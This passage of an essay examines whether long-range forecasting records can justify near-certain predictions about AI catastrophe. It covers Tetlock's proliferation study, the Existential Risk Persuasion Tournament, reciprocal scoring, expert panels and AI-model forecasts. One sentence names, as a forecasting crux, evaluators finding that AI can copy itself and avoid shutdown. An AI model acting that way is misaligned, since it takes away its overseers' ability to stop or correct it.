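Over 25 years, the proliferation specialists' error score was half that of the base-rate rule, even though the rule had the benefit of hindsight. On average, the specialists gave a probability of 72 percent to proliferation that happened and 9 percent to proliferation that didn't, while generalists gave 52 and 13 percent. This is good evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. On borders, both groups beat the simple rules, but specialists did no better than generalists.

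The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested in a comment on the study that the difference may come from how regular the causes are. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) largely agreed with him in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. A country that wants a bomb has to complete a few well-understood steps, and a specialist can check how far it has got. Borders change for reasons that differ from case to case, so knowing a lot about Quebec doesn't help much with Eritrea.

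Another commentator, Etel Solingen, proposed that generalists had relied too much on one theory, that states in a lawless world must be able to defend themselves and so will eventually want nuclear weapons. The forecasts partly fit this explanation. Generalists gave Japan and South Korea each a 10 percent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years and Saudi Arabia 14 percent, while specialists gave 5, 5 and 6 percent. But the specialists' figures for Germany and Iran were slightly higher than the generalists'. If Solingen is right, the generalists had a plausible argument for why nuclear weapons would spread but gave too little weight to what stopped the spread, such as sanctions and domestic politics.

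Forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period got longer. If a country has a 20 percent chance of going nuclear within five years and the risk stays constant, its chance is 36 percent over ten years and 67 percent over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10 percent or more ended up below the figure this calculation gives, although proliferation specialists came closest. People who think about the next few years and then give a figure for the century may make the same mistake.

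### How often did unlikely events happen?

The study counts how often events happened after someone had given them less than a 50 percent chance. This is the closest it comes to testing confident forecasts, and the counts combine all three time periods.

| Topic | Group | Forecasts below 50% | Event happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | Specialists | 792 | 2% |
| Proliferation | Generalists | 1,711 | 4% |
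| Borders | Specialists | 1,066 | 9% |
| Borders | Generalists | 2,238 | 10% |

Always predicting no change would have been wrong 8 percent of the time on proliferation and 15 percent on borders, so these error rates reflect some skill. Forecasts that gave an event more than a 50 percent chance did much worse. On proliferation, the event did not happen in 23 percent of such forecasts by specialists and 45 percent of those by generalists. On borders, the figures were 24 and 27 percent.

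A 2 percent error rate is twenty times the 0.1 percent that 99.9 percent confidence allows. It also doesn't measure how reliable near-certain forecasts are, because it combines answers of zero with answers as high as 40 percent.

The answer scale makes a proper test impossible. As in the earlier project, forecasters answered in steps of 0.1. When some complained that this was too coarse for unlikely events, the researchers told them to write zero for anything below 5 percent. Zeros made up 65 percent of all answers. A forecaster who saw a 0.1 percent chance of a Swedish bomb would have given the same answer as one who saw a 4 percent chance. Tetlock and colleagues regret the choice and recommend a continuous scale for future studies.

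The 25-year forecasts covered only 82 questions, too few to test 99.9 percent confidence even with a finer scale. A perfect record on 82 independent questions would show only that the error rate was below about 3.6 percent, and many of these questions concerned the same countries.

The log scores suggest that some of the very low probabilities hurt the forecasters' results. The researchers counted every zero as 1 percent to avoid infinite penalties. Even so, both groups scored 0.51 on 25-year forecasts about borders. Someone who always stated the base rate would have scored about 0.53, so most of the forecasters' lead under the Brier score disappears.

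### If there had been a nuclear war

In 1997 the researchers also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Proliferation specialists averaged 5 percent for 10 years and 11 percent for 25, while everyone else averaged 13 and 18 percent. The two groups' averages for 100 years were nearly the same, at 40 and 42 percent.

No one used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists got better scores. The researchers also calculated what the scores would have been if a nuclear war had broken out. The table averages the 10-year and 25-year forecasts.

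| What happens | Brier, specialists | Brier, others | Log, specialists | Log, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war by 2022 (actual) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

If a nuclear war had broken out early in the period, the forecasters with the best scores would have had the worst. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this follows from logic alone, because a surprise catastrophe hurts experts' scores more whenever they see less danger than other people do. Nobody knows how close the world came to nuclear war in those years, so we can't tell whether the experts scored well through good judgment or luck.

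The absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence about who was right. If one person gave nuclear war a 5 percent chance over ten years and another gave it 13 percent, they gave ten years without one a 95 and 87 percent chance. That outcome is therefore only about 1.09 times as likely under the first forecast (0.95 / 0.87). Similarly, each year without an AI catastrophe is only slight evidence against someone who expects one within a century, unless they said it would probably come early.

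Tetlock and colleagues conclude that researchers who want forecasters to take cataclysms seriously should use the log score. They argue that the Brier score suits routine events, but that the log score penalizes forecasters much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to a disaster that then happens. This brings forecasters' incentives closer to the interests of society, which has far more to lose from underestimating a catastrophe than from overestimating one.

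This argument works well for disasters that leave survivors to score the forecasts, but less well for human extinction, because nobody would be left to penalize the people who had said it wouldn't happen. The log score also penalizes equally confident false alarms just as heavily.

### Older forecasts

People were making long-range forecasts long before Tetlock began scoring them. Muehlhauser looked into the track record of those earlier forecasts and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from it.

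Many of the old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters expected that by 2000 automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that only did well on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check decades later. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers later found two sources to check it against, but the two disagreed substantially, and one counted people from age 15.

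The forecasters rarely gave numerical probabilities, which is the biggest gap in this evidence for anyone interested in extreme confidence. Without those numbers nobody can check their calibration, and words such as "likely" are too vague to replace them.

Studies of long-range forecasts usually have no simple rule to compare them with, so a good record may only mean that the questions were easy. Most forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their answers. Where one method seemed to beat another, the studies were rarely designed to show why. Muehlhauser was also unsure how far results from carefully chosen questions would apply to grant-makers' hurried and often vague forecasts.

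He nevertheless commissioned a new study. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, including the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*. Mullins and her colleagues at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology were able to check 435 of them against what happened. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date.

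After dropping 12 outliers, all of them failures, they found success rates of 34 percent for forecasts of ten years, 33 percent for 11 to 20 years and 37 percent for more than 20 years. They estimated that random guesses would have succeeded 21 percent of the time. Forecasts that extended numerical trends did best, at 49 percent, while those that relied on expert opinion succeeded 17 percent of the time. Forecasts about the economy had the lowest success rate of any subject, at 18 percent.

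Longer-range forecasts appear no less accurate than shorter ones, but they were judged more leniently. A ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years, while a 30-year forecast could be off by nine. The report's claim that every method beats guessing is too strong. Expert opinion scored below the 21 percent that the report expects from guesses, and the statistical test showed only that the shortfall could be due to chance.

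Muehlhauser found further problems in the results. The study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1978 forecast said that 55.2 percent of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 percent, but the study counted the forecast as a failure because the rate had already reached 55 percent in 1985. He also found the estimate for random guesses unconvincing, and he advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. It can't show whether anyone was justified in being 99.9 percent confident, because it has no stated probabilities to compare with the outcomes.

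### What carries over to an event with no precedent

Tetlock and colleagues describe two readings of this evidence. Radical skeptics think long-range forecasting is futile because tiny events, undetectable at the time, change the course of history. They say the 25-year study asked easy questions during a calm period, and that special knowledge still didn't help with the questions about borders, which made up nearly half the total. Meliorists, the more moderate camp, reply that only some subjects are predictable and that researchers should find out which.

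The researchers grant part of the skeptics' case. They chose questions that gave forecasters a chance, and they had few forecasters and few events. They also think both camps can explain away almost any result, so they want each to say in advance how well experts would have to do to change its mind. Skeptics who say that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead still have to explain the proliferation specialists' results. Luck may explain them, but the specialists kept their advantage when the researchers counted only the countries that acquired nuclear weapons, and again when they added Iran.

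A skeptic would say that superintelligence is even less predictable than borders. Borders have changed many times, yet people who studied those changes still gave less than even odds to many later changes, and no one has ever seen a superintelligence. On this view, nobody can justifiably be 99.9 percent sure of catastrophe or 99.99 percent sure of safety. The skeptic has no reason to give catastrophe a low probability either, since being unable to foresee a disaster doesn't make it unlikely.

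A moderate would answer that past accuracy still counts for something. Tetlock and colleagues note that ignoring the best forecasters altogether would require certainty that some abrupt break had made their skill worthless. Extending the trend in the scores suggests that proliferation specialists would still beat a coin flip after 100 years, while border forecasters would fall to that level soon after 50, but the trend is based on only three points. A moderate would then ask which parts of the superintelligence problem are like forecasting proliferation. Whether a company can afford the computers for a larger AI system may be one, because the requirements are fairly well understood. Predicting how a superintelligence would behave, and how governments would respond to it, seems more like forecasting borders.

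The moderate position gives some reason to listen to people with good forecasting records, but it comes nowhere near justifying 99.9 percent confidence. Its best example is a group of specialists who answered questions about a weapon that several countries had already built. Events they thought less likely than not still happened 2 percent of the time.

In the study, forecasts that something wouldn't happen were right much more often than forecasts that it would, mostly because the questions were about things like borders and nuclear arsenals, which usually stay as they are. Someone who expects no superintelligence for decades can appeal to this tendency, but it doesn't support someone who expects superintelligence soon and is sure it will be safe. That forecast already assumes an enormous change, and there are no earlier cases to show what usually follows.

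## How can a forecast be judged before its outcome is known?

If superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to record that Yampolskiy was right and LeCun was wrong. If it doesn't, people can mark Yampolskiy's forecast wrong only after a deadline has passed, and he usually doesn't give one. The long record of failed doomsday predictions is also one-sided, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. Betting doesn't solve the problem, since a trader who correctly bets on extinction can't collect the winnings.

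A forecast of a catastrophe could be scored if there were survivors, but scoring one about 2100 would still mean waiting decades. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes. They score short-range forecasts by the people who make the long-range ones, test how well forecasters predict one another's answers, and bring together people who disagree to see who changes their mind. They also put the same questions to panels of experts and, since September 2026, to language models.

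### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote a summary with the institute, 169 people took part. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes the forecasting process. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed their forecasts online in separate groups and could revise them. Next, the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate and another round of revisions. Finally, participants saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

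The table gives the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction, which the organizers defined as a population below 5,000.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction from AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but eight times for 2100. Both groups were more than 99.9 percent sure that it would not happen by 2030, but neither was that sure about 2100. The superforecasters' median for 2100 was 0.38 percent, or odds of about 262 to 1 against. That is at least 38 times LeCun's estimate, which was at most 0.01 percent and had no deadline.

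The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is one in a million, far lower than any person's track record could support. They presumably meant that they could see no way for the event to happen within eight years.

These forecasts are unconditional, so they partly reflect doubts about whether anyone would build very powerful AI. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' from 2 percent to 6 percent. The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everyone answered the survey. Someone who held both superforecaster medians could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5 percent chance, since a higher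 chance would push the overall risk above 0.225 percent. Even the experts' 6 percent is far below Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent, although AGI as defined here need not be superintelligent.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side in the persuasion tournament materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

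That pattern also has an innocent explanation, since someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the next two years. The lack of change in the forecasts is harder to justify. If two well-informed groups each regard the other as competent, their disagreement should make both less sure, and it apparently didn't.

Clancy used the tournament's pandemic forecasts to weigh the benefits of faster science against its dangers. Some critics of such numbers reject this use altogether. Clancy considers the forecasts the best anyone could feasibly produce, but not necessarily correct. He also had to choose between the experts' forecasts and the superforecasters', because by his calculation the experts' implied a yearly extinction risk from biotechnology 140 times as high.

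### Rewarding people for predicting each other

The organizers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 and 2030. For later years they used reciprocal scoring, a method Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that nobody can check. Participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted the superforecasters' and experts' answers. They scored better the closer these predictions came to the actual answers.

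Suppose the experts' median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI is 3 percent. Someone who predicts a median of 4 percent misses by one point, and someone who predicts 13 percent misses by ten. If the penalty is the square of the miss, the second person's penalty is 100 times as large. The actual risk of extinction doesn't affect the penalties, so the first person scores better whatever that risk is.

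Karger and colleagues use another example to explain why this might still encourage accuracy. Anna, Bob and Charlie have to predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer, so they could win without any work by all saying zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modeling, they can win only by answering 500 million, so they have to do the modeling too.

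The example assumes that everyone who works hard reaches the same answer and that this answer is probably the most accurate. In the paper's mathematical model, each forecaster's research produces an estimate equal to the truth, θ, plus an independent error that averages zero. Her own estimate is then her best guess at what the others will say, so she reports it, and the average of many such reports is close to θ. If everyone's research also has a shared error, b, that nobody notices, each forecaster still reports her own estimate for the same reason, but the average is close to θ + b. The forecasters all score well despite being wrong. Reciprocal scoring can discourage careless answers, but it can't detect a mistake that all the forecasters share.

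Reciprocal scoring can also discourage forecasters from using what they alone know. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who has read a relevant article in an uncommon language. If she expects the other team to miss it, she gets a better score by ignoring it. They propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 percent.

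This remedy works for facts that people accept once they see them, but not for disputed arguments. If Yampolskiy had a sound proof that nobody can control a superintelligence, and the other forecasters read it but weren't convinced, he would still score best by predicting their low estimate. He could have stated his own 99.9 percent separately in the tournament, but no accuracy prize covered forecasts for dates after 2030.

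Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers they could check. They asked 1,284 people to forecast things like COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather less than four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for being closest to the truth, and another for being closest to a panel of superforecasters. A third group knew that the winners would be drawn at random.

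On the main measure of accuracy, the first two groups did about equally well, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person considered possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewarding accuracy directly. So people who try to match good forecasters do roughly as well as people who try to predict the outcome itself, at least where the good forecasters are known to be accurate. Nobody knows whether superforecasters are accurate about extinction.

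In the tournament, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, 16 people, had a median of 0.088 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all AI experts.

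A risk of 0.088 percent means slightly more than 99.9 percent confidence that AI won't cause extinction this century. This is the closest the tournament comes to supporting such confidence, but there are several reasons not to rely on it. Hadshar notes that superforecasters got higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have scored higher because they know how their colleagues think.

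People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's forecasts of the risk. If everyone's guesses about others lean toward their own view, people with common views will score better than people with unusual ones, regardless of who is right.

### How the short-range questions turned out

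By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI, three of which were about scores on standard tests of AI systems.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
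|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying those ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but that is valid only if the four questions are independent. They aren't, because a single surprise about the pace of AI would raise all four results, so the evidence is much weaker.

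The four questions give some reason to trust the experts more about extinction too, since people who expect slow progress will see less danger before 2100. But in the survey after the tournament, even when superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median estimate of the risk rose only to 1 percent, half of what the experts gave without that assumption. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what powerful AI would do, which none of the four questions tested.

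The superforecasters came closer than the experts on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' overestimate was larger.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individuals in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but the medians still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

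The organizers wanted to know whether accurate short-range forecasters see more or less danger in the long run. The correlations between short-range accuracy and forecasts of the various existential risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so neither Yampolskiy's side nor LeCun's can claim that the better short-range forecasters agree with it.

This result also makes it harder to trust the best reciprocal scorers' low risk estimates. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who are good at reciprocal scoring are also good at short-range forecasting. But if skill at short-range forecasting explained their lower estimates, the most accurate short-range forecasters should have given lower estimates too. With only 38 questions, the organizers could have missed a weak relationship. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have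 affirmed that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1 percent and experts 9 percent.

### Bringing the two sides together

The tournament's participants may have changed their minds so little because they hadn't engaged deeply enough with each other's arguments. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to each other. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked for 31.

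According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The concerned group's median was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Many participants said that something other than the arguments they had heard changed their forecasts.

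Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this disagreement, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought powerful AI would probably arrive. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. They differed more on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

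The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The skeptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. This outcome is broader than existential catastrophe, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the forecasts for that. Still, many of these skeptics were confident that little would go wrong by 2100, but not that AI is safe.

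The researchers traced part of the disagreement to general views about the world. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones extinct. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

In the comments on the summary, one reader argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably wrong too. Another reader thought the concerned group had to make such an argument, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can just say that it never has. The first reader's point seems strong against 99.9 percent confidence in catastrophe, but weaker as a reason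 for 99.9 percent confidence in safety, because the superforecasters earned their records mostly on short-range questions, where assuming slow change is usually right.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close, on average, only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides.

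People who are very confident must think it unlikely that evidence will change their minds much. A person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold after seeing the evidence. Suppose a skeptic gives catastrophe a 0.12 percent chance but would go up to 10 percent if METR found those abilities. She can give that finding at most a 1.2 percent chance, because 1.2 percent of 10 percent is 0.12 percent. Likewise, if someone is 99.9 percent sure of catastrophe but would drop to 90 percent after a particular discovery, she can give that discovery at most a 1 percent chance.

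Near-certain forecasters can make their forecasts testable early by listing the events that would change their minds and saying how likely each one is. If an event they gave a 1 percent chance happens in 2028, that counts against them long before a 2100 deadline. If they can't name any such event, nothing that happens before the deadline can count for or against them.

One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Deferring to peers may be sensible, but it makes agreement among eleven people weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their opinions independently.

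### A panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth survey, from May and June 2026. Participants were asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years.

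If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert gave such a catastrophe a 0.08 percent chance by 2030 and a 2 percent chance by 2100. If AI progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, those chances were 1 percent and 10 percent. The median expert was therefore 99.9 percent sure of avoiding this catastrophe only for the next four and a half years, and only if progress was slow.

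A panel can show which assumptions the experts' numbers depend on and how opinion changes over time. It can't show whether the experts are right until its questions resolve, though some may do so fairly soon. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Both groups thought that if this happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031.

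Small differences in wording can change the answers a lot. Another expert panel, reported by the University of Queensland (2026), considered 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to lead to catastrophe if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years. But that panel counted any of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy as a catastrophe. A million deaths is about 0.01 percent of humanity, roughly a thousandth of LEAP's threshold.

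In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanked the institute for correcting an error in how it had reported a question that asked participants to predict other people's answers. A person's guess at what others will say can differ from what she believes, which is also a problem for reciprocal scoring.

### Forecasts by AI systems

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, which asks language models questions about catastrophes every week. At launch it used four models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

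The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the medians of the four models' first forecasts. The table compares them with people's forecasts of nearly the same event, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills roughly 10 percent or more of humanity.

| Forecasters | Date | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
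| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO language models | September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models' medians were close to those of the AI experts in 2022 and two to three times those of the LEAP experts for 2050 and 2100. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). Their median for the next 12 months was 0.01 percent, which is 99.99 percent confidence that no such catastrophe will happen in that time.

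The institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because language models have become good at short-range forecasting. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. It also noted that the comparison relied on extrapolation because the superforecasters' answers dated from 2024.

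Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*. It said the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and had barely updated their forecasts. It also cited the institute's own finding that an older model, GPT-4.5, had given forecasts almost identical to the market prices it was shown. The company has a commercial interest in this dispute, but its objections are reasonable.

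A separate competition with new human forecasts also suggests that AI systems perform about as well as human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025.

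Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't make a forecast for 2100 reliable, whether the forecast comes from a superforecaster or from a model that matches superforecasters on those questions. Agreement among models may also be weak evidence that they are right. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of the field, notes that combining models helps only if they make different errors, and recommends watching for failures that several models share. The AIRO models have probably learned from many of the same texts, and when they search the web they may find the experts' published numbers. Their forecasts could then partly repeat the human opinions they seem to confirm.

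Language models can be overconfident, much as people can. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on subjects such as science, logic and reading. On average, the models were 88 percent confident and 79 percent correct. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, the models guessed how long a person would live, given only sex and current age. They were 34 percent confident of being within a year of the truth, when the actual chance was about 10 percent. Models that reason before answering were much better calibrated on this task. All 11 models are now old, and none of the questions was about world events.

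More recent models did well on a task closer to risk forecasting. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 estimated how often an AI system would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other systems. Their average calibration error was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. Even 1.6 points is sixteen times the distance between 99.9 and 100 percent, so a model this well calibrated on average could still be wrong far more than once in a thousand forecasts made at 99.9 percent confidence.

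A model can also look accurate because it usually predicts that events won't happen. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a study in which PaLM 2, an older Google model, appeared accurate because its negative bias suited questions about rare events. A model with this bias would score very well on forecasts of catastrophe in every year without one.

Extreme confidence is easier to test in language models than in people. Supporting 99.99 percent confidence takes roughly 30,000 forecasts without an error. A person making one a day would need about 82 years, but a model could make them in days. ForecastBench's organizers already generate some questions automatically from data such as economic statistics and stock prices. With enough independent questions, they could test whether a model's 99.99 percent forecasts about next month's unemployment figures are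 right that often, but they could not run the same test on its forecasts about extinction.

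## How have confident predictions about AI turned out?

People have been making predictions about AI since the 1950s, and many of those predictions can now be checked. Some people were sure that machines would soon match humans, others were sure that they wouldn't, and both groups have made serious mistakes.

### Predicted dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a timeline for AI to match human intelligence. Armstrong converted each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the person had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The most common forecast, made in 34 of the 95 predictions, was 16 to 25 years ahead.

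Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, all because they expected AI too early. Since AI had not arrived by then, predictions that it would arrive in 2100, or never, could not yet have failed. The failures therefore count against the people who made those predictions, but they do not show that skeptics were better forecasters.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding is that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this finding rests on a spreadsheet error, and both men accept this. They apparently misread a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, where "expert authority" was one possible answer. An expert who used a mathematical model therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts' opinions could count as an expert. At least five people, including the futurist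 Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

Armstrong then compared the predictions by profession. Among people working on AGI, 54 percent of predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers. Among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, the figure was 13 percent, and half of their predictions put it more than 75 years away. These differences don't show which group was right, and Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

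*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, still quotes the mistaken finding in its discussion of calibration. Its main point doesn't depend on that finding. AGI is a one-time event that hadn't happened, so nobody had a record of predicting it, and good calibration on short-range questions may not carry over to it. The review also finds no evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the subject relative to superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

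The dates experts give also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the large survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labor was 2116. A survey only a year before had put the first date at 2060. Anyone who was then 99.9 percent sure that the date would fall within a decade of 2060 would have all but ruled out 2047, the experts' median a year later.

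### Forecasts with stated probabilities

A date alone doesn't show how confident the forecaster was. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, tried to get people to be more specific. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), he complains that people with confident opinions tend to keep them vague. They say AI can never reason, which nobody can refute, rather than that it will never pass a particular exam.

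He posted about 30 questions. For half of them, readers give the probability that something will happen, and for the other half they give a range they are 90 percent sure contains the answer. Readers who leave an email address get a message every January from 2026 to 2030 showing how their predictions have held up.

A well-calibrated person who gives 90 percent ranges for 15 of the questions should miss one or two. If the questions were independent, the chance of missing four or more would be about 6 percent, so four misses would be a fair sign that the ranges were too narrow. But a year of unexpectedly fast progress could push many answers out of range at once. The exercise can help identify people who are far too sure at 90 percent, but it can't distinguish 99 percent confidence from 99.9.

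At least one group of experts has done well with 90 percent ranges. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that events had fallen outside the ranges only once, when AI failed to beat humans at the video game Angry Birds in time, but it describes this record as much less impressive in light of a second survey. A range can also succeed because it is wide. Wide ranges are sensible under uncertainty, but their success doesn't support near-certainty about a particular outcome.

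Forecasters who gave probabilities haven't all erred in the same direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the speed of progress. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament a year later, both superforecasters and experts underestimated it.

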